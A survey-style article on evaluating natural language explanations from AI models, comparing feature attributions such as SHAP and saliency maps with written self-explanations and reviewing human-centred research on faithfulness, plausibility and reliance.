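# Human-centred evaluation of natural language explanations from language models

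## Feature scores, written explanations and human-centred research

An explanation of an AI system's output is an account, for a particular person, of why the system produced that output. People want such accounts because a neural network turns an input into an answer through a long chain of arithmetic, and nobody can simply read a reason off the numerical weights it learned in training. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a notorious case in which neural networks beat older methods at predicting which pneumonia patients would do badly. In the training records, however, patients with a history of asthma died less often, because doctors knew they were in greater danger and treated them sooner. A hospital that trusted a model that had learned this pattern could have sent those patients home.

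Researchers in explainable AI, the field that studies this problem, use its terms inconsistently. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses "interpretability" for how models work in general and "explainability" for why a model produced a specific output. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), like some other researchers, use the two words interchangeably in *Explainability for Large Language Models*. The field distinguishes more consistently between global and local explanations. A global explanation covers a model's general patterns, which an auditor looking for bias may want. A local explanation covers one output. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of a customer who wants to know why the bank rejected a particular loan application. The explanations that language models write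 about their own answers are mostly local.

### Scores for the parts of an input

The usual way to explain a single output in the 2010s was feature attribution, which scores each part of the input, such as a figure on an application form, a word in a sentence or a patch of an image, for its influence on the output. Some methods delete or mask one part at a time and record how much the output changes. Others use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a part of the input changes very slightly. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model roughly matches the original model only near that input, and its weights serve as the scores.

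A saliency map shows the scores as highlighting or a heat map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to image classifiers by mapping the areas of a picture that counted towards a given class. The same display works for text. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) uses the example of a fact-checking claim about the county where the Rodney King riots took place. The highlighted words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", and the reader has to work out how they fit together.

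One attribution method has an unusually firm mathematical footing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called it SHAP and built it on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players, and the model's output is the payout. The score of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

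Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any set of features that excludes *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The term in square brackets is the change in expected output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction weights this change by the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* when all features are added one by one in random order. The Shapley value of *i* is therefore the average change in expected output when *i* is added, taken over every possible order.

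Suppose a lender's model scores an application from two features, income and debt. The approval score is 0.50 with neither feature known, 0.70 with only income known, 0.40 with only debt known, and 0.45 with both known. The two features can be added in two orders, so each order gets a weight of one half.

| Order of arrival | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25 |
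| Debt, then income | 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.125 | −0.175 |

The two values sum to −0.05, the change from the starting score of 0.50 to the final score of 0.45. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and combine it with two others. A feature missing from the input must score zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score must not fall. They proved that among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have all three properties.

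The theorem takes *v* as given, but most models cannot accept a form with the income left blank, so the "score with only debt known" has to be estimated. SHAP defines it as the model's average output over the incomes that go with that debt. In practice, many implementations assume that the features are independent, which is doubtful for income and debt. The number of values of *v* needed also grows quickly, from four for two features to more than a million for twenty, so scoring the words of a long document requires approximation. Zhao and colleagues warn that for language models with billions of parameters, even standard attribution methods can require too much computing power to be practical for ordinary users.

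### The same decision in sentences

A natural language explanation explains a model's output in sentences, whether a person or a program wrote them. Suppose the lender refuses every application that scores below 0.50, including this applicant's. There are at least three ways to write about the refusal, and they differ in where the words come from.

A verbalised attribution is a feature attribution that a template or a language model has put into sentences, such as "Income raised the approval score by 0.125, and debt lowered it by 0.175." Its content comes from the scores, and the template or model determines only which scores are mentioned and how they are worded. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) formalised the task as these two choices.

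The other two kinds need a model that generates text. Suppose a language model, a network trained to predict and produce text, processes the same application and outputs a decision. It may answer "decline" and then add a post-hoc rationale, such as "I declined because the debt is too large for this income." Or it may produce a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before it answers: "The income is steady, but repayments on the existing debt would take up most of it, so a new loan looks unsafe." Both are self-explanations, since the same model produces the explanation and the output it explains.

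The order of writing makes more difference than the wording does. In Sun's notation, *x* is the input, *y* the answer, *z* a post-hoc rationale and *r* a reasoning trace. The symbol ~ means that the model draws the item on the left from the probability distribution on the right:

$$\text{post-hoc rationale:}\quad y \sim p(y \mid x),\qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, y)$$

$$\text{reasoning trace:}\quad r \sim p(r \mid x),\qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, r)$$

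In the upper line, the answer comes before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have helped produce it. In the lower line, the answer depends on the input and the trace together, so the trace could have contributed, but only experiments can show whether it did and how much. The verbalised attribution fits neither line because it comes from someone outside the model who probed it by varying its inputs.

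Expert systems, programs of hand-written rules from the 1970s and 1980s, could explain a medical diagnosis in writing, and other early systems produced explanations by filling in templates. In the 2010s, neural networks began to learn from data how to write explanations. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, describe their method as the first to produce natural language justifications for a deep image classifier. The classifier sorted photographs into 200 species of North American birds, and a sentence generator received the image features and the predicted species. Training pushed the generator towards sentences that resembled people's descriptions of the photograph and that allowed a second network to identify the species. A plain caption might mention a large bird with a white neck and black back, which fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross.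 The explanation for the grebe also mentioned its red eye, which distinguishes it from the albatross.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how the network reached its output (a certain filter had a high activation), from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justification because it would be more useful to people who know nothing about computer vision. That was sensible for a bird guide, but it means that a good sentence from their system could describe the bird accurately and have little to do with what the classifier computed.

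Two years later, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) supplied the data that the field lacked. The researchers took a standard collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and paid 6,325 crowd workers to explain the labels in writing. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker explained that holding a stick implies using hands. The researchers then trained some networks to predict a label before explaining it, and others to write an explanation first and take the label from that alone. Predicting the label first barely changed accuracy, which was 83.96 per cent, compared with 84.01 per cent without explanations. But when the researchers graded the first 100 test cases by hand, only about 35 per cent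 of the explanations accompanying correct labels were correct. Networks that explained first lost about two points of accuracy, but the best of them wrote correct explanations 64 per cent of the time.

The order alone may not explain that gain. The researchers had selected the predict-first network purely for its label accuracy, and the best explain-first network had an extra attention mechanism, without which its figure was just under 50 per cent. The graders also counted an explanation as correct if it argued well for the label, without checking whether it described how the network had reached that label. In the later thesis, Camburu explicitly warns that generated explanations can reassure users with sound arguments and still misrepresent how the model decided.

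Language models could later produce explanations without a special dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a large enough model will write out intermediate steps if its prompt contains a few worked examples. With eight examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model reached the best accuracy at the time on a benchmark of mathematical word problems. The method was meant to improve answers, but as an important by-product, the steps also looked like explanations. From then on, anyone who could type a request could get an explanation in fluent prose.

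### What makes the research human-centred

Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that an explanation's effectiveness depends on what the person receiving it already knows and what they want it for, and is not a property of the model. Human-centred research therefore judges an explanation by what a particular person can do with it. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, proposed the name for this approach and wrote that designers first have to work out "who" the human is.

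The loan example shows why that comes first. A developer looking for a bug can use +0.125 and −0.175 more or less as they are. The applicant probably wants to know how much debt to pay off before applying again, which the scores don't show. A loan officer wants to know whether to overrule the model, and a regulator wants to know whether it discriminates. Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers about the questions that users ask of AI products, and collected more than 50 questions in nine categories. "Why this output?" is only one category. Others are "why not a different one?", "how would I get a different one?" and "what if the input changed?", and some concern the training data or the system's overall performance.

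Most explainable AI methods are published without a test on the people they are meant to help. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large bibliographic database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms such as "user interview" or "human evaluation" in their titles or abstracts, and the team read those and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had run a study with people. This is a minimum, because a paper that reported its user study only in the body counted as having none. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had evaluated with users. Some of the papers without a study presented their explanations as obviously understandable because they were short or in natural language. Suh and colleagues reply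 that short texts in a reader's own language are often confusing.

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another, and complained that most of explainable AI relied on researchers' own intuitions about what a good explanation is. Miller found that everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they often leave the other thing, which philosophers call the foil, unspoken. For example, saying that Elizabeth was hot explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is an equally good reason for either. A refused loan applicant may likewise be asking why they weren't approved, why they weren't offered a smaller loan, or why they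 were refused when their neighbour was approved, and each question needs its own answer. SHAP also has a foil, but one that an applicant would be unlikely to choose. It explains how the model's score differs from 0.50, the score the model gives without any information about the applicant.

Everyday explanations are also selective. An event has many causes, and people pick one or two, favouring abnormal ones. Explanations are social too, in that the explainer adapts the account to what the listener seems to know, says no more than is needed, and expects follow-up questions. Miller adds that causes satisfy people more than probabilities do, and argues that a list of causal factors does not become an explanation until somebody has fitted it to a question. By these standards, a sentence giving the debt as the reason looks much more like an explanation than a column of scores does. But Miller's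 findings concern the explanations people give and accept, and people can accept false ones. Miller notes that if the aim is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may serve the explainer better than the true cause.

Most later work on testing explanations uses Doshi-Velez and Kim's three-level scheme. Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on their real task. Loan officers, for example, handle applications with and without the explanations, and the researcher counts the bad decisions they catch. This gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend human-written explanations as a baseline in such studies. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay participants can replace experts. They might choose the better of two explanations. Given an input and its explanation, they might also predict the model's output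 or say what would have to change for the output to be different.

Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces human participants with a measurable proxy. One such proxy is the number of features an explanation mentions, on the theory that fewer features are easier to follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate once studies with human participants have shown that the proxy tracks the quality it stands for. By their definition, using a language model in place of a human rater (an "LLM judge") is also functionally-grounded evaluation, even if its ratings resemble human ones.

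The tests differ in what they measure as well as in who takes part. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reports what determined the model's output, and *plausibility* is how convincing or reasonable it seems to its reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argued for keeping the two apart. If the lending model had really reacted to the applicant's postcode, the sentence about debt could satisfy every loan officer who read it and still give the wrong reason for the decision. *Simulatability* is how far an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on other inputs, such as the same application with half the debt. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* means accepting the output when it is wrong, as when a loan officer approves a bad loan because the model recommended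 it and gave a well-written reason.

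## How a sentence differs from a saliency map

A refused loan applicant can learn that debt counted against them from a score of −0.175 or from the sentence "The debt was too high." The two differ in the kind of claim they make about the model, how they are produced, and what they leave the reader to infer.

### What each one asserts

An attribution method assigns one number to each part of the input. A reader who knows the method can interpret that number the same way for every input. The debt score, for example, gives the same kind of information about every applicant, and the method can't provide any other kind.

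Someone who explains the refusal in words can express far more than a saliency map can show. They can give a cause ("the debt was too large"), a rule ("the lender refuses anyone who scores below 0.50"), an exception ("unless a guarantor signs"), a gap in the evidence ("there was no payslip") or a doubt ("the debt was probably the deciding factor"). But words are less precise. "Too large" has no unit, and two readers may take "probably" to mean quite different odds.

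Words can also express an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In the loan example, income adds 0.20 alone but only 0.05 when the model already has the applicant's debt, which averages to a Shapley value of +0.125. Income would have the same Shapley value in a second lender's model that has no interaction, where income always adds 0.125.

| What the model knows | First lender's score | Second lender's score |
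|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Income only | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| Debt only | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| Both features | 0.45 | 0.450 |
| **Shapley value of income** | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| **Shapley value of debt** | −0.175 | −0.175 |

The size of the interaction is the score with both features known, minus what one would expect from adding up their separate effects:

$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{income}) - v(\text{debt}) + v(\text{neither})$$

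For the first lender this is 0.45 − 0.70 − 0.40 + 0.50 = −0.15, and for the second it is zero. The Shapley formula splits the −0.15 equally between the two features, so income gets 0.20 − 0.075 and debt gets −0.10 − 0.075, and the resulting values don't show the interaction. For an applicant who has already declared the debt and is deciding whether to provide proof of income, that proof would add 0.05 at the first lender and 0.125 at the second, yet the two sets of Shapley values are identical. The sentence "Income adds 0.20 by itself, but only 0.05 once the debt is known" is true of the first lender but not the second.

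Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, point out that giving each feature one weight also hides what they call curvature, where the effect of a change depends on its size. They adapt an example from Miller. A person who thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee won't change their mind if told it has three wings, because it may have lost one. Two wings, however, would suggest a fly. The person would want both eight legs and no wings before believing it was a spider. A single weight for "wings" can't express these conditions, which take only a few sentences to describe.

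This is a limit of scoring features one at a time, and researchers can also score combinations of words. *Beyond Word Importance*, a 2018 paper on sentiment classifiers, measured negation by taking the score of a whole phrase and subtracting the scores of the negating word and of the words it negates. The results clearly separated phrases such as "isn't a bad film" from phrases such as "isn't very interesting". But a sentence of twenty words has 190 pairs of words, as well as larger groups, and few readers would go through all their scores, whereas a good writer would pick the one that mattered.

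Negation is a useful test because the word "not" does almost nothing by itself. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) ran LIME on a classifier that had judged "This movie is not bad" to be positive, and LIME gave "not" a positive weight. The weight was accurate for that sentence, but a reader who applies it to "This movie is not very good" will wrongly expect "not" to make that review more positive too. Ribeiro and colleagues call this problem unclear coverage, because the explanation doesn't show which other inputs it applies to.

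Their remedy was an if-then rule, which they call an anchor: if a review contains "not" and "bad", the model predicts "positive". Let *f* be the model, *x* the original review and *A* the set of words in the rule. A program generates altered reviews *z* that keep the words in *A* and replace others, and accepts the rule if

$$\Pr_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\bigl[f(z) = f(x)\bigr] \ge 0.95$$

where *D*(*z* | *A*) is the distribution of those altered reviews. If either word is missing, the rule makes no prediction. An anchor is nearly a sentence already, but it has a tested range, which ordinary prose almost never has.

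Suppose a heat map highlights "not" and "bad" in a review, and two people put it into words. The first writes that "not" made the review positive because it reversed "bad". The second writes that "not" made the review positive because the model treats "not" as a sign of praise. Both explanations fit the heat map, but the first implies that the model will judge "not good" to be negative, and the second that it will judge it to be positive. At least one of them is wrong, and typing "not good" into the classifier would give strong evidence of which. The heat map supports neither prediction. The sentence is therefore more informative than the map, but it can also be false in more ways.

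Heat maps are even worse at explaining decisions that depend on something missing from the image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, show that image classifiers often use such absences. A network may count the lack of another breed's snout as evidence that a dog is an Irish setter. Standard attribution can only colour what is in the picture, so it cannot mark the missing snout. Hesse and colleagues instead compute attribution scores for "Irish setter" on photographs of other dogs, where the snout is present and receives a negative score. The method works, but it needs extra photographs, and someone who saw only the heat map for their own dog would not learn that the absence mattered.

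A sentence can cite the absence of something as evidence, which is difficult to show by highlighting the input. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) uses the medical term "pertinent negative" for a factor whose absence is necessary for the classification, and gives the example of a diagnosis that depends on the patient having no sputum or chills. People who highlight text by hand face the same difficulty. Tan (2021) observes in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* that researchers studying personal attacks in online comments can ask volunteers to mark the attacks, but a harmless comment contains nothing to mark. A written explanation can state that nobody in the comment insults anyone.

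### Where the content comes from

A program computes an attribution by a known procedure, so a regulator with access to the lender's model could repeat it and get the same numbers, apart from sampling error. The numbers may not reflect what drove the output, but a critic knows which steps to check, such as how the program estimated the score of an application with the income left blank.

A self-explanation is more output from the model. The model produces "because the debt is too large" in the same way as it produced "decline", by generating words that are likely to follow the text so far. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, argue that language models imitate the human explanations in their training data, perhaps within limits set by later training. In one of their examples, a model put the sum of 1/7, 1/17 and 0.54 at 0.8117, when the right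 answer is about 0.7417. Asked to explain, it replied that the two fractions add up to 0.7117 and that adding 0.54 gives 0.8117. The fractions actually add up to about 0.20, and 0.7117 plus 0.54 is 1.2517. The reply has the form of a worked sum, but its steps don't lead to its own answer. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the error is dated, but their explanations are still generated text, and only experiments can establish whether those explanations are accurate.

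The origin of a sentence also affects what kind of explanation it is. A causal explanation describes what produced the output. A justification, as Miller defines it, gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. Hendricks and colleagues chose justification for their bird classifier. The literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) credits William Swartout's 1983 program XPLAIN as one of the first systems to distinguish the two. The review warns that a justification can serve to win acceptance rather than to inform. Its example is an appeal to authority, in which the user is told that the system draws on the best physicians in the country. That claim may be true without explaining anything about a particular patient's diagnosis.

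"The debt is too large for this income" could be a justification for refusing a loan or a causal explanation of the model's refusal. Someone could challenge the justification by showing that the applicant can comfortably afford the repayments, and the causal explanation by halving the debt on the form, running the model again and getting the same refusal. Either can hold without the other. If the debt is unaffordable but the postcode caused the refusal, the justification is sound and the causal explanation is false.

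Whether a person needs a justification for an answer or its cause depends on what they are doing. A child who wants to know why 12 divided by 4 is 3 will be happy with an example that Kunz and Kuhlmann use, in which four people share a pizza cut into 12 slices. It doesn't matter if the explainer worked out the answer another way. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know what caused the decision. A developer investigating a wrong answer also needs the cause, because any argument that the answer is right must contain a mistake or leave something out, and a model that always justifies its answers will produce such an argument.

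### What the reader has to supply

Neither a sentence nor a saliency map makes its whole meaning explicit. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) studied highlights, the simplest form of saliency map, which either mark a word or leave it plain. They looked at models in which a "selector" chooses some words from the text and a "predictor" gives the answer from those words alone. Researchers had regarded such highlights as faithful by construction because the predictor received no other words.

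Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review whose writer finds a documentary about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed by its length. The model wrongly classifies the review as negative because its training data linked the word "Iran" with negative reviews. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the classification. But people avoid giving such a reason, and the selector has learned to imitate highlights made by people, so it passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which answers "negative". The highlight accurately records what the predictor received, but a reader will conclude that the model overreacted to "disappointed", which is a much less serious mistake than treating "Iran" as a sign of a negative review.

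A selector could, in principle, encode the verdict in the position or number of the words it highlights, rather than in their meaning. To measure how much information the pattern carried, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict a model's verdict from the positions of the highlights alone. On one set of film reviews, it was right 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. They add that this doesn't prove that the predictor used the pattern, only that nothing in the design prevents it.

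Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people use an explanation to work out a chain of causes (*causal attribution*) and also read beliefs and purposes into it (*social attribution*), as they do even with moving shapes on a screen. A reader who sees highlighted words imagines that a person chose them, perhaps to summarise the text before making a decision, or perhaps to support a decision already made. The two-part models don't guarantee that the highlights were chosen in either way. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for *aligned faithfulness*, which means that an explanation gives accurate causal information and that the model also behaves as people expect from the purpose they attribute to it.

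They propose reversing the order of work. The predictor first answers from the full text, the selector then picks some words, and a final step verifies that those words alone lead to the same answer. A reader can then safely take the highlight as evidence that supports the answer, which is a real but modest gain. In the Iran example, "disappointed" might well pass the check, since the word could be enough for a negative verdict. The reader would still be wrong to think that it had caused the verdict on the full review. The remedy works only for people who know that the highlight doesn't show what caused the answer.

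People also misread heat maps for reasons unrelated to purposes. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from reviews, with each word coloured by a score, and asked them to rate how important a given word had been to the model on a scale from 1 to 7. The colour alone was supposed to answer the question, and in the main study the researchers had assigned the colours at random. Yet the ratings also varied with the word's length, position and sentiment, among other things. Short words tended to get lower ratings, but replacing the heat map with a bar chart removed the effect of word length. In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that the colours of neighbouring words changed how important a word seemed.

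Sentences may not solve all these problems, even though a writer can spell out what a colour leaves open. Drawing on psychology, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people make sense of behaviour by asking what in the world affected someone, how that person understood it, and what would have happened otherwise. People tend to ask the same questions about an AI system, and when an explanation leaves out an answer, they fill it in from their own assumptions.

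Suppose a heat map highlights "Mexican" in the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" This shows the reader which part of the input had an effect, but not how the model interpreted it. The reader has to guess whether the relevant contrast is with another country's food ("Best Indian") or another kind of dish ("Best fish"). Now suppose a classifier labels a cat as a carnivore, with the written explanation "because it has whiskers". This tells the reader how the model supposedly interpreted the picture, but not which part of the picture was responsible. The reader sees whiskers on the cat and assumes they were the cause, but the model may have mistaken long blades of grass for whiskers. If so, it will also label other animals carnivores because they are standing in a meadow, which the reader won't expect.

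Text therefore shifts the problem more than it solves it. A longer explanation could cover the grass, the whiskers and the contrast, but short explanations usually leave out at least one of them. Prose also encourages readers to imagine a mind behind the explanation. *LLMorphism* (2026) traces this to the fact that, for most of history, open-ended, meaningful language came overwhelmingly from people. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), some participants judged written rationales to be more human-like when they matched the participants' own thoughts. This is awkward because an explanation should tell readers about the model rather than repeat what they already think. The effect has limits, though. In a board game experiment, *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) found that a robot that explained its moves seemed more human-like than one that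 only announced them, but no more intelligent or competent.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can follow the causal links in a reasoning trace. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple school mathematics problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later "target" sentence. If the target's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They showed 80 people 50 such targets, each with four earlier sentences, and asked which one the target depended on. Participants also saw how the target would change. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 per cent. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was correct only 40 per cent of the time.

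These figures need some care. Most readers want to know which considerations settled the answer, but participants were tested on what steers the next sentence, which is harder. In one question, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and the target was a plain restatement of a fact from the problem. Removing the filler changed what the model wrote next, but may not have affected its final answer. Scores also differed between the two models, at 38 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21 per cent on Qwen-3's. Even so, the traces look like ordinary reasoning, whereas a heat map looks like something that needs a key, and people who read the traces as ordinary reasoning got the links wrong.

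### Human explanations as a model and a standard

Since language models learned to explain from people, it is worth asking what people provide. Tan sorts the human explanations in language-processing datasets into three types:

- **Proximal mechanism** is an account of how to get from the text to the label. One text introduces the album *No Way Out* and adds that "it" came out on July 1, 1997. The explanation for accepting the claim that the album dates from 1997 is that "it" refers to the album and the date belongs to the release.
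- **Evidence** is the relevant part of the input. For the same claim, it is simply the two sentences about the album.
- **Procedure** is a rule that someone can follow. To decide whether a text describes two people as married, check whether the words "and his wife" stand between their names.

A highlight can supply evidence, but Tan argues that evidence alone does not explain, because it leaves out how one gets from the words to the label. A sentence can supply both. *LiTEx* (2025) offers some support for this distinction. The researchers compared explanations that language models wrote for pairs of sentences with explanations written by people. Giving the models highlighted words brought their explanations no closer to the human ones, and sometimes took them slightly further away. Giving them the type of reasoning to use brought them closer.

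Comparisons of this kind treat human explanations as a gold standard, but Tan gives several reasons to doubt that they deserve this status, starting with their quality. In e-SNLI, a dataset of explained sentence pairs, one worker had to explain why men at a gay pride festival are attending a festival, and wrote that the men are attending the festival. Another had to explain why bikers on a stone road are on a stone road, and brought in a bike competition. The workers had no trouble with the labels. People can give the right answer without being able to explain it, just as most drivers know that turning the key starts the car but couldn't describe how.

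People's reports of their own mental processes can also be highly inaccurate. Tan cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 work showing this, and later research in which people used legitimate information to justify admissions decisions they had really based on race. Explanations also depend on the instructions people are given. One team asked volunteers to highlight the most important words that would persuade someone to see a film, and another asked for every word that reflected the sentiment. Researchers published both sets of highlights as explanations of sentiment.

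Scoring a model's explanation by its similarity to a human one has a more basic problem. Even a perfect human explanation describes why a person would choose the label. A language model that reproduced it word for word would get the highest similarity score, whatever had led the model to its own answer. This problem does not affect Doshi-Velez and Kim's use of human explanations as a baseline, because they compare how well people perform a task with each kind of explanation, not how closely the words match.

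Kunz and Kuhlmann examined how closely a language model's explanations resemble human ones. They chose 200 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written instructions, that might call for an explanation, and used answers by OpenAI's GPT-4. At least two of the three raters found an explanation in 137 of the answers. The raters then checked whether the explanations were selective (naming only some of the contributing factors), illustrative (using examples), subjective or misleading, four features that researchers had criticised in human explanations. Selective and illustrative explanations were common, with 79 and 86 in the paper's table but 61 and 58 in its text. Subjective ones were rare, with one in the table and eight in the text, and misleading ones were almost absent, with none in the table and one in the text.

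The near absence of misleading explanations is only partly reassuring. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that a language model wrote the instructions, so GPT-4 could probably answer them correctly, and an explanation is less likely to mislead when the answer is correct. They tried the sum with the awkward fractions for this reason. In addition, their question was about whether an explanation argued for a wrong answer. Raters had no way to see whether an explanation misdescribed how GPT-4 had reached a correct one.

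The selectivity matters more, because omissions are harder to notice in a sentence than in a set of scores. The Shapley values in the loan example must add up to −0.05, so if someone left one out, the rest would not match that total. A sentence that names only the debt looks complete whether the model used two features or twenty. Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that such an explanation could leave out a biased factor and make the decision seem fair.

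The study used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so it is best read as a record of how one model explained itself at that time. Later work has looked at whether such explanations help people. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people tried to learn a problem-solving strategy with explanations written by a language model, explanations written by experts, or no explanation. The experts' explanations were brief and kept to the central rule, while the model's were longer and more elaborately organised. LLM judges rated the model's explanations highly, but people who received them did no better than people who received none. The experts' explanations did help learners who started with higher scores, although the researchers describe this subgroup comparison as exploratory.

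## Turning feature scores into prose

A saliency map and a self-explanation differ in both their form and the source of their content, so an experiment comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. A verbalised attribution comes closest to separating the two differences because it puts the same scores as the map into words. This should change only how the scores are presented, but in practice it often changes the content too.

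### From prediction to paragraph

*Saliency Map Verbalization* gave an early formal account of the process. A model *m* reads the words *W* and makes a prediction. An explainer *e*, such as SHAP, produces the scores *S*, and a verbaliser *v* turns them into a text *S*<sub>V</sub>:

$$S = e(W, m), \qquad S_V = v(W, S)$$

The model appears only in the first equation. The verbaliser works from the scores alone, so it can't correct them if they misrepresent the model. The researchers therefore distinguish the faithfulness of the scores to the model from the faithfulness of the text to the scores, and call the latter *explainer-faithfulness*. A text is not explainer-faithful if it cites a word that isn't in the input or gets the direction of a score wrong. Even a perfectly explainer-faithful text can mislead if the scores are wrong.

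Even an accurate text leaves out some of the scores, so the researchers measure its *coverage*. They add up the absolute values of the scores the text mentions and divide by the same sum for all the scores.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a complete example. A model predicted how much electricity a household near Paris would use in one week of November 2009 from nine features: consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year, and the number of public holidays. OpenAI's GPT-4o then explained the forecast for a lay reader.

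| Step | In the example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 175.44 kWh, against a baseline of 177.37 | The forecast may be wrong (the household used 208.20) |
| Scores | Nine SHAP values, the largest being +24.0 for the week of the year | The scores may misrepresent the model |
| Prompt | The scores, the features, the model's usual errors, and a request to explain how far to trust the forecast | The designer may ask for things the scores can't supply |
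| Text | Three of the nine scores, and advice to trust the forecast | The writer may drop, distort or add content |

The three scores in the text were +24.0 for the week of the year, −13.5 for consumption six weeks earlier and −11.8 for consumption the week before. Together they make up about 82 per cent of the total, so coverage was high. But GPT-4o wrote that seasonal factors had raised the forecast "slightly", although the season had the largest effect. It attributed the two negative scores to "decreases in recent usage", but those scores are for consumption in two particular weeks and do not show that a decrease affected the forecast. GPT-4o also told the reader to "reasonably trust" the forecast within a margin of 25 kWh, when the forecast was out by almost 33. SHAP values describe how the forecasting model arrived at 175 and do not measure how close that figure is to the truth. GPT-4o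 based its advice on the forecasting model's general error figures, and gave it because the prompt had asked for it.

A template avoids most of this. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, a program inserted high-scoring words and phrases into hand-written sentences. The results were repetitive but could not contain made-up claims. The researchers also gave the scores to GPT-3.5, whose texts were livelier but less reliable. GPT-3.5 once changed a reviewer's "good premise" to a "bad premise". With film reviews, it misinterpreted negative scores in more than a quarter of its texts, often because "negative" was also the name of one of the two classes.

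Explingo, a 2024 system that writes prose from SHAP values, was designed to prevent such errors by having the language model only reword an existing explanation. MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* reports that adding more style rules made the model more likely to introduce errors, so the aims of natural-sounding and accurate prose conflicted to some extent.

### Lists and stories

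Researchers disagree about how much style an explanation needs. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, distinguish a *description*, which lists features and their scores, from a *narrative*, which connects them into an account of why the prediction occurred. Their example is a 22-year-old loan applicant whom a model classed as a good credit risk. The description lists the credit amount as the most important feature, with a contribution of +0.13, followed by age, with −0.12, and so on. In the narrative, the amount pushes the decision towards bad risk, age acts as "the strongest counterweight", and the smaller factors complete the shift to good risk.

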